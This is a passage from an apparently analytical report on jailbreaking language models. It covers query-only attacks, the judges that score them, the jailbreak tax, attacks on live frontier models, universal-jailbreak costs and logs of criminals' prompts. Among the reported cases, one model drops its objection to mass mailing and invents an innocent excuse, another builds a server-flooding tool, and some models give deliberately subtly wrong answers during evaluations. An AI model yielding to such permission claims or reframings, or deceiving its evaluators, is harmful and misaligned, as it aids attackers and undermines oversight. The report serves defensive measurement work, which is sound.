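Query-only attacks can also draw on a great deal of knowledge about other models and reuse techniques that have already worked elsewhere. The attacker models in PAIR and TAP were trained on large amounts of text, and their instructions include persuasion styles that people had found effective. Andriushchenko and colleagues refined their standard prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Zhang, Ding and colleagues reused versions of it.

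This prior knowledge may be becoming more important. *For Research Purpose Only* (November 2026) describes an attack that uses published jailbreak research. Its lead over other methods was clearest on frontier commercial models, where earlier black-box attacks often succeed far less. *Claudini* measured how much such knowledge helped agents in the white-box setting. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best error of 0.12 on its training task with the full library, but only 2.12 with just the original GCG and internet access. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03.

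An attacker can also train this knowledge into a model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that a language model trained to carry out prompt injections on one frontier model also succeeded on others, including GPT-6-Luna, with no further training. The trained attacker writes new prompts for each target, so its skill at attacking transfers rather than specific prompts.

A query-only attack does not use a substitute for the target's own behaviour, but it may still use a judge, a predictor, an attacker model and jailbreaks that other people have already developed.

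### Where hybrids fall

Asking what the target's replies decide helps to classify attacks that combine several kinds of access.

| Attack | What the attacker prepares elsewhere | What the target's replies decide | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burzyński and colleagues | Altered copies of the target | The last stage of training | White-box |
| Papernot and colleagues | Images altered on a surrogate | How the surrogate is trained | Transfer |
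| Nurlanov and colleagues, on hosted models | Up to 20 prompts per request | Which of the prompts works | Transfer with several tries |
| Hayase and colleagues, on GPT-3.5 | A local model's shortlist of changes | Which changes to keep | Hybrid |
| Jawad and colleagues | A classifier that scores replies | Which strings to try and keep | Query-only |
| PAIR and TAP | An attacker model and its instructions | What to try next | Query-only |

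A simple calculation shows why a local model can save so many queries. Suppose a share p of all candidates would work on the target. The local model shortlists a share a of those that would work and a share b of those that would not. The chance that a shortlisted candidate works is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If one candidate in 1,000 works, and the local model shortlists half of the working ones but only 1% of the others, a shortlisted candidate has a 4.8% chance of working. The attacker then needs about 21 queries on average instead of 1,000. The shortlist leaves out half of the working candidates, so the attacker has to generate and screen more of them, but this takes only computation on the attacker's own machine.

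If the local model is unrelated to the target, a equals b and the chance falls back to one in 1,000. An attacker who sends only one prompt will then almost certainly fail. An attacker who keeps querying can still succeed, but the local model no longer reduces the number of queries needed. This may be why Hayase and colleagues could use Mistral 7B to guide an attack on GPT-3.5, even though they considered it unsuitable for pure transfer.

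## Whether compliance measures harm

A query-only search finds prompts that score well with its judge, whatever the judge measures. If the judge only checks that the model hasn't refused, the search will find prompts that prevent refusals, but the replies may be useless.

A reply is useful to an attacker only if it is relevant, specific and correct. Depending on the judge, a published success rate may count only such replies, or it may also count replies that answer a different question without refusing and replies that appear to comply, opening with "Sure, here is how" but then giving vague advice.

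A complete answer to a harmless request is still harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought one was clearly against OpenAI's policy to answer, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

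### Word lists, model judges and rubrics

The judge that takes the least compute is a list of phrases. With a refusal list, a reply counts as a success unless it contains wording such as "I cannot". With an affirmative list, it counts if it contains wording such as "Sure". A model judge reads the reply and gives a verdict or a score. A rubric lists in advance what a harmful answer to a particular request would contain, so the model only has to check for each item.

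In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a rubric for each of 200 requests, with an average of 4.3 items per rubric. They collected replies that had failed in five recognisable ways and measured how often each judge wrongly counted them as successes. Three of the judges were model judges from earlier work.

| Judge | Agrees, then declines | Gives only general advice | Just rewords the request | Garbled text | Misunderstands the request |
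|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal list | 8% | 36% | 88% | 74% | 73% |
| Affirmative list | 85% | 62% | 34% | 45% | 66% |
| PAIR's judge | 17% | 10% | 17% | 15% | 12% |
| HarmBench's judge | 31% | 13% | 64% | 36% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT's judge | 22% | 25% | 17% | 11% | 39% |
| Rubric | 6% | 9% | 5% | 4% | 7% |

The refusal list counts garbled text as a success because nonsense contains no refusal phrases. It can also miss real successes. If the list includes the word "illegal", a reply that explains how to do something illegally counts as a refusal. When Huang and colleagues ranked black-box attacks, the refusal list gave almost the opposite order to the rubrics.

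The percentages are approximate, because a language model sorted the replies into the five groups and a few of the replies did contain harmful information. Better support for the rubrics comes from two experts who labelled 700 replies. One agreed with the main rubric judge on 97% of them and the other on 95%, and the experts agreed with each other on 93%.

Huang and colleagues also report that attacks previously credited with success rates above 90% reached at most about 30% under their rubrics. Part of that drop comes from defining the success rate differently. Their rate is the average share of rubric items that the replies cover, so an attack that obtained half of the items on every request would score 50%, while a yes-or-no judge might give it 100%.

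The same applies to their finding that rubrics reduced the variance between judge models by at least 76%. When two models disagree about one of four rubric items, their scores differ by 0.25, compared with 1 when they disagree about a yes-or-no verdict. Some of the reduction would therefore occur even if the models made just as many mistakes.

### Panels

Researchers can also use several models to check each apparent success. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Claude models and sent every reply the search flagged to a panel of five models from different companies. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five labeled it harmful.

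The panel upheld 47% of the 6,840 flagged replies. The share ranged from 15.5% for PAIR on Opus 4.8 to 93.8% for TAP on Fable 5.1. Without the panel, PAIR's success rate on Opus 4.8 would have been more than six times as high. The TAP run on Fable 5.1 used a different model to score replies during the search, so the range doesn't only reflect differences between attacks and targets.

The panel's members also differed in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the flagged replies, while the other four each confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. Since Gemini rejected most replies, a reply usually needed the votes of all four other members to meet the four-vote rule. In an earlier panel of three, one member had confirmed at least 99%, so its vote added almost no information.

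The number of votes required to count an attack as successful can change which model looks safer. When one vote was enough, the attacks that Franco ran on all three models succeeded on 10.4% of attempts with Opus 4.8 and 9.9% with Fable 5.1. When the verdict had to be unanimous, the rates were 1.4% and 4.1%.

Franco also read a random sample of the Fable 5.1 replies that the panel had unanimously confirmed. About a fifth opened like refusals but then supplied what the attacker had asked for. One reply described the request as emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". A refusal list would classify this reply as a failed attack, and so might a person who read only the opening. Franco counts it as a jailbreak, though the list of tactics could also help someone protect themselves.

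The judges on a panel can agree and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four model judges with human raters and found some requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. People have not checked the verdicts of Franco's panel on a large scale. The panel also judged only replies that the search had flagged, so it could remove false successes but not recover harmful replies that the first judge had missed.

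### Measured error rates

The safety organisation FAR.AI checked its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, against people. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as a success only if the judge scores it at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance, and rates it as containing at least half of the harmful items in a rubric.

On 600 human-labelled replies, the combined judge agreed with 89.0% of the labels. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies labelled as failures and missed 23.6% of those labelled as jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues had asked people to recheck every reply on which the judge and the first label differed, without showing them the earlier verdicts. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise measured agreement but not lower it.

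The labellers were experienced in attacking models but were not experts in chemistry or biology. They judged whether a reply was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was correct. Two labellers given the same reply generally agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors affect a reported success rate. If a share α of the replies is truly harmful, the expected reported rate is

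TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. FAR.AI's figures give a TPR of 0.764 and an FPR of 0.023, which would have the following effects:

| Truly harmful replies | Reported as harmful | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 3% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 25% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 79% |
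| 50% | 39% | 97% |

The same judge therefore overestimates the attack success rate on resistant models, where the true rate is below about 9%, and underestimates it on more vulnerable ones.

In practice, the error rates also vary. FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless replies about chemical threats but less than 3% of those in every other domain. It missed about a third of the jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If a resistant model mostly gives flat refusals, which are easy to recognise, the false-positive rate on its replies may be well below 2.3%.

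Differences like these can make equally safe models look unequal. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each of two models' replies are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The reported success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge labels more harmless replies as harmful for the first model and misses more harmful replies for the second.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much lower judge accuracy than FAR.AI does. A judge flagged 6,642 replies from four open models as harmful, but people who rated the same replies considered only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. The paper prints the harmful and harmless percentages the wrong way round. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

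The two studies can both be right. One judge had already flagged every reply in *A Coin Flip for Safety* as a successful attack, so the sample excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But a reported success rate depends on these flagged replies, and a judge's high overall agreement with people is weak evidence of how many of them are harmful.

### Selecting the judge's mistakes

False successes accumulate over repeated tries just as real ones do. With FAR.AI's false-positive rate of 2.3% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false success among 100 harmless replies is

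1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

An attack that sent 100 prompts per request would appear to succeed on about 90% of requests even if the target never wrote anything harmful. With 30 prompts per request, it would appear to succeed on about 50%.

In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after a correction for false positives. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged replies that are harmful, which understates the attack's success if it has produced several flagged replies for the same request. If each reply had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, at least one of five would be harmful about 70% of the time. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their original best-of-N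 tests by checking the flagged replies by hand.

A stricter definition of success can also keep chance errors from counting as jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain, a rate that scattered false positives could not produce. Missed jailbreaks then become the larger problem. If the judge missed 23.6% of harmful replies from every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. Many jailbreaks did reach the threshold, so the judge probably misses fewer replies from some attacks than from others, but FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks is still likely to be too low.

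In practice, a judge's errors are correlated, because it tends to make the same mistake on similar replies. In repeated sampling, this concentrates the false successes on fewer requests, so the share of requests affected would be below 90%. In a feedback-guided search, it can produce more false successes, because the attacker copies and alters the prompt that produced the misjudged reply, and the altered copies produce similar replies that the judge misjudges again. In the terms of Price's equation, the prompts inherit a high score that is unrelated to harm. Retesting them with the same judge would repeat the mistake, so the attacker needs a different judge or a person who can recognise a useful answer.

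*A Coin Flip for Safety* found no consistent rise in human-rated harm as attacks optimised their prompts. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because people rated only replies that the judge had flagged. The attacks could have produced more harmful replies in total without increasing the harmful share of the flagged ones.

A false success can also hinder the attacker. A search that stops at the first flagged reply may end with useless instructions, and a longer search may use its remaining queries to refine the wrong prompt. An attacker who wants working code can at least run it to check, but one who seeks advice because they lack expertise may have no way to tell that the advice is wrong.

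*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong or harmless in practice. This tendency varied unpredictably even within a model family, but more capable models were better at writing such answers. The paper says these answers can act as a honeypot, a trap that occupies malicious users. Probes of a model's internal activations can detect the deception, but an attacker with only API access cannot run them.

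### The jailbreak tax

Honest attempts to comply can also be wrong, because the jailbreak itself may interfere with the model's work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about biology or mathematics, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before,

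where "before" refers to the model without the added refusals and "after" counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the attack. PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on primary-school mathematics by about 91%, while an attack that filled the prompt with examples of compliance caused little loss. Telling the model to ignore the instruction to refuse caused no loss, so the added refusals had not damaged the model's abilities.

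Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training by rewording mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs. PAIR and TAP got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%, depending on the attack. Across the experiments, an attack's success rate did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. A search that rewards any answer therefore does not favor prompts that preserve accuracy.

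Larger Llama models did not have a lower tax in that study, but a later one found a clearly lower tax in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with harmless biology questions. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result. Averaged across the jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%.

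The two studies tested different kinds of attack. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and stronger models lost less performance partly because they were better at decoding it. Zhu and colleagues did not test PAIR or TAP, so those attacks may still greatly reduce the performance of current models.

At least one query-only attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, barely reduces the model's accuracy. It searches for a prefix that gets a request past a safeguard classifier. At the highest reasoning setting, it reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by 2%. In a test on Sonnet 4.5, the prefixes that best evaded the classifier reduced accuracy no more than the others did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model can ignore the prefix and answer the unchanged question.

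Timm and colleagues cite the study by Zhu and colleagues as evidence that the loss in performance from jailbreaking disappears as models improve, but the results are more mixed. Losses were generally larger on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues also tested only Claude models, and most of their jailbreaks do not get past the classifiers now in use.

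### When partial help matters

A less accurate answer can still be dangerous. At its highest reasoning setting, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every benchmark. An attacker may therefore get more help from a strong model impaired by a jailbreak than from a weaker one that answers freely.

How much a loss of accuracy reduces harm depends on the task. Suppose a plan has ten steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and a jailbreak reduces that by 7.7%, to about 88%. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole plan is correct falls from 60% to 27%. But an attacker who can test each step can ask again when one fails, so the loss adds only a few queries. The loss also matters less to someone with relevant training, who may need help with just one step.

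The harm also depends on what the attacker could have done without the model. Nikolić and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether an internet search would have provided the same help. No judge, however accurate, can determine this from the request and reply alone. Doing so would require comparing what people can achieve with and without the jailbroken model.

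## Tests of live models and records of real misuse

Most of the experiments described so far used small or old models. In 2026, several groups attacked the leading companies' new models through their APIs, and security researchers obtained logs of what criminals had asked such models to do. The tests measure how often particular attacks work. The logs show which methods some attackers use, but they are poor evidence of how often those methods fail.

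### Automated attacks on three Claude models

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 through an API that returned only text. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including malware, fraud and hate speech. Uncensored open models wrote the attack prompts. The success rates count only replies that a panel of five judges confirmed as harmful.

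Two of the attacks, TAP and PAIR, use the target's replies to rewrite prompts. PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) rewords each request once to make it more persuasive, for instance by appealing to authority, and uses no feedback. Franco also sent each request in six fixed disguises, such as an encoding or a role-play template.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
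| PAIR (about half of the requests) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The disguises clearly did worst, but the table makes the gap look larger than it is. TAP's rate is the share of requests on which a whole search succeeded, and with Franco's settings a search could send up to 24 prompts, while the disguises' rate is the share of single prompts that succeeded. Franco sent 46,956 disguised prompts to Opus 4.8, and 80 of them worked. Even if each success was on a different request, the disguises worked on only 1.0% of requests. TAP therefore did at least eight times as well on Opus 4.8, though not necessarily the fifty times as well that the table seems to imply.

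About half of TAP's successes came in the first of its three rounds (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1). These shares are approximate because Franco reports different totals for confirmed jailbreaks in these runs, 393 and 685. Feedback from the target can't explain the first-round successes, and if Franco ran TAP in its original form, selection by score could have helped only in the third round.

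As with PAIR, later rounds had only the harder requests left, so their low yield doesn't show that feedback failed. But the early successes weaken Franco's conclusion that the jailbreaks came almost entirely from adaptive attacks. About half of TAP's successes needed only a rewording that gave the request a plausible context, such as security training, without any adaptation to the target's replies.

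On Fable 5.1, PAP's single persuasive version of each request succeeded almost as often as a search with up to 24 prompts, which also suggests that rewording matters more than a long search. On Fable 5, however, PAP succeeded on only 0.4% of requests, while TAP succeeded on about 3% in its first round. TAP could send three prompts in that round, but the extra prompts probably don't explain a sevenfold difference. The kind of rewording seems to matter too, and what works on one model may not work on its successor.

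### When the model returns nothing

Many of Franco's attempts got no reply. Across TAP and PAP, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco also calculated success rates for the answered attempts alone.

| Attack, answered attempts only | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
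| PAP | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The differences between the models mostly disappear for TAP but not for PAP. Franco concludes that Fable 5 seemed to resist TAP largely because it tended not to answer, but that it really did resist persuasion.

For a provider or an attacker, the success rates for all attempts are the better measure of the whole system, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply and a classifier that blocks an exchange has worked as intended. The conditional rates, which count only answered attempts, describe how the models behave once they reply. The answered attempts also differ from model to model. A system that blocks the most blatant prompts leaves a larger proportion of subtle ones, which may be more likely to succeed. The conditional rates matter more if someone finds a way to stop the blocking, since Fable 5 might then be about as vulnerable to TAP as Opus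 4.8.

Fable 5.1 resisted attacks less well than Fable 5 overall, but Franco used a newer attacker model against it, and that model also scored the prompts during the TAP search. A better attacker could explain part of the decline, but not why TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The target itself had therefore probably changed, improving in some areas and perhaps getting worse in others.

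Each model also had its own weak points. Across TAP and PAP, 9.2% of attempts on cybersecurity requests succeeded with Opus 4.8, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with much stricter cybersecurity classifiers, which may explain the difference. Although Fable 5.1 had a low average success rate, 45.6% of attempts on requests about psychological manipulation succeeded with it.

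### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI asked how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 static attacks. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together the other 500.

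To save money, they first tried every attack on eight requests per domain and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72, where an attack had to meet the 75% threshold to count as universal.

| Target | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
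|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for the previous Claude and GPT flagships, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), the August update to a separate leaderboard by the security company F5, lists Fable 5 as a new entry at the top for security and Grok 4.5 as one at the bottom. Timm and colleagues' results put the same two models at the extremes.

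On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, so most of this advantage must have come from knowing which techniques usually work. Someone with that knowledge may need only one or two tries on Grok and has little use for a search.

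FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, but has to be sure it works reliably. An appendix estimates that this would cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain, except in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. All these estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

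FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that a $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one domain, and none of the random or expert attacks was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

### How firm is the $14,000 bound?

The bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is based on the chance of finding no universal attacks in a random sample of 1,000. If a share q of all such attacks were universal, that chance would be (1 − q)^1000, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.003. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of this kind are universal, and that an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one.

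The dollar figure also depends on the cost of testing each attack. In FAR.AI's calculation, fully confirming an attack takes 103 queries, but a sensible attacker tries eight first and drops the attack if it does badly. For Grok 4.5, this lowers the estimated cost from $719–$954 to $102–$206. But for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues report the same bound of $14,200 with and without the eight-query test.

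That would be right only if nearly every attack passed the test, but on a well-defended model nearly every attack should fail it. An attacker who dropped almost all of them after eight queries would pay about 8/103 as much, or roughly $1,100. By this reckoning, the data show that a universal jailbreak costs at least about five to eleven times as much to find on the stronger models as on Grok 4.5, but not that it costs over a hundred times as much. The true gap could be far larger, since the stronger models may have no universal jailbreak of this kind. The ranking of the models doesn't change.

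The bound also applies only to random combinations of FAR.AI's techniques. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies, because running them for so many requests and models would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can be especially effective on the most robust targets. A search guided by feedback might therefore find a universal jailbreak for less than the bound, or find one where random combinations never would.

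### Static attacks in the two studies

Franco's fixed disguises almost never worked, while hundreds of FAR.AI's static attacks worked on most requests in a domain. The results differ mainly because FAR.AI found all of its universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini, which Franco did not test. FAR.AI's static attacks produced no universal jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, which both studies tested. Franco's conclusion that obfuscation alone no longer works on frontier models is therefore too broad, although it holds for the two Claude models on which Franco tried it.

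Another difference is that Franco applied one disguise at a time, while FAR.AI could combine a fictional setting, a persona, an encoding and a follow-up message in a single attack. A model that recognises each technique separately may still fail against a combination of them.

FAR.AI also defines static attacks more broadly than Franco does. Its definition includes any prompt written without seeing the target's replies, even if a language model wrote it for that particular request. PAP and the first round of TAP are both static by this definition. Such attacks did work on the Claude models, and PAP alone produced close to half of all confirmed jailbreaks on Fable 5.1. FAR.AI's count of zero is consistent with this, because an attack that works on 8% of requests is far from universal.

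### Attacks over several turns

In a conversation, an attacker can respond to a refusal or approach the harmful request gradually. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single prompts with conversations on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Their data from Cisco's tests contained 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. These are some of the results:

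| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Conley and Chang conclude that success rates for single prompts do not predict how well a model will resist attacks over a conversation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe in the first column, but the multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4.

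The Amazon results show that the difference between the two columns reflects more than the effect of extra turns. An attacker who can continue a conversation can also stop after the first reply, so extra turns should never reduce success on the same requests. If they appear to, the two tests must have used different prompts or counted successes differently, and probably did both. The two sets of prompts cover different subjects, and the multi-turn rate is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations that eventually did. Each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. The rise for GPT-5.4 may therefore be partly due to a difference in how hard the requests were.

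Comparing models within one column avoids this problem. The same multi-turn attacks on nominally the same model, Grok 4.1 Fast, succeeded about half as often with reasoning turned on. The choice of model also mattered more than the attacker's strategy. Of the five strategies that Conley and Chang compared, role-play succeeded most often, at 29.9% across all models, and gradual escalation least often, at 20.0%. For each strategy, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

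Even a clean comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks wouldn't isolate the value of feedback. In PAIR, the target receives each prompt separately, and only the attacker model has the history of earlier attempts. In these conversations, the target's earlier answers become part of its input and may make it more likely to continue. A script of fixed messages could benefit from this without adapting to the replies. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that a finished product might add.

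### Stronger safeguards and newer models

In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack using one-bit feedback had got past two deployed safeguard classifiers. The attack on each classifier cost a few hundred dollars and took over 600,000 queries, sent from accounts exempt from bans.

UK AISI's human experts have also jailbroken models. The institute reports having jailbroken every model it has tested, though some safeguards now take more time and skill to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of its researchers, Davies (2025) put the time needed at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and differences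 in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the improvements to companies' work on safeguards.

None of these studies tested the flagship models on the market in December 2026. The newest model tested was Fable 5.1, and Franco's results for it suggest that a later release may be less resistant to attacks than the one before.

### What attackers type

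In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs from people who used AI for hacking, fraud and spam. The logs came from computers running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed them online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

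The attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the Talos researchers found no sophisticated encodings or other elaborate tricks. The attackers said that they owned the target systems, or that the work was for a bug bounty (a reward for reporting security flaws) or a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose. Some split a task into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions. One wrote a general authorisation into the model's long-term memory, so that it applied to every later conversation.

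These attackers did use feedback, though in a much simpler way than the automated searches. One operator wanted help sending mail to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the operator's website, and described the plan as close to phishing. When the operator argued that the mailing was legal, the model conceded the general point but kept its main objection. The operator then claimed that the recipients were former users of the site, and the model withdrew its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. The model's explanation of its refusal was a form of graded feedback, because it showed the operator which claim would overcome the objection.

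Cisco Talos concludes that the safeguards provided little protection, even when they did respond. Its own cases are more mixed. One model refused to help look for weaknesses in an app on the messaging service Telegram, and the attacker spent a long time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work. Another model refused to build a fake personnel form for stealing passwords, or to run an exploit against a company's live website without written authorisation. In other sessions, the same user got help with attacks by claiming to own the target.

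In one case, a user with little programming knowledge asked a model for a tool to flood servers with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model built it and began to object only when the requests made the real purpose clearer. Its refusals then held, but the user already had a working tool and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

Claims of permission work because they are often true. Security professionals make the same requests as criminals, and the text of a prompt rarely shows which wrote it. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models also have to serve people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Someone who asks how to make a nerve agent has far fewer believable excuses, and FAR.AI's and Franco's results show that resistance differs greatly by topic, so the logs are better evidence about hacking than about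 other kinds of misuse.

SecuriTricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) describes traffic from attacks on five applications by several independent operators. The traffic suggested that the operators had told a model the work was a contest or security research. References to such research appeared in odd places, including passwords and session names, apparently because the model had copied wording from its prompt into the code it wrote. This supports what Talos found without depending on exposed logs. But the traffic doesn't include the prompts, so it can't show whether the model refused at first or would have refused a plain request.

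Reports of serious misuse often show that a model helped someone cause harm without establishing that they had to jailbreak it. Timm and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on an espionage campaign run largely by AI, as well as press and academic accounts of lone attackers who used models to plan violence and a terrorist group that used them in its operations.

### Who is missing from the logs

The Talos logs come from people who made mistakes with their own security, and who may also be less likely to use advanced methods. For example, among 1,000 attackers, 700 might rely on plain claims and 300 on automated search. If 5% of the first group and 0.5% of the second exposed their logs, researchers would find about 35 logs with plain claims and one or two with automated search. About 96% of the logs would then show plain claims, though only 70% of the attackers rely on them. The logs contain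 no elaborate attacks, which shows that many criminals don't need them, but others may still use them.

Providers' own records probably have the opposite bias. A company that finds misuse by looking for suspicious activity will tend to catch automated searches, which produce many refusals and blocked prompts, but miss false claims to own a server, which look like ordinary customers' requests. Stolen accounts also make attackers harder to identify. Axios reports that some of the attackers seemed to be using businesses' compromised accounts and access tokens, so the provider's records would show a legitimate customer.

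Neither kind of record gives a success rate. Cisco Talos describes cases but doesn't count how many harmful requests the models answered or refused. Attackers who gave up after a few refusals would leave short logs that may never attract attention, and people who never tried because they expected a refusal would leave none. Safeguards may deter many such people, but logs from active criminals can't show whether they do.

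### The dispute over Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for a small number of trusted partners, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model because of a single reported jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

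The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities in software. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* points out. The government was worried about how such a capable model could help hackers.

Anthropic argued that the technique was minor, but did not deny that it worked. Its classifiers deliberately block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the company said the Amazon result fell within that margin. It reported that three other models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

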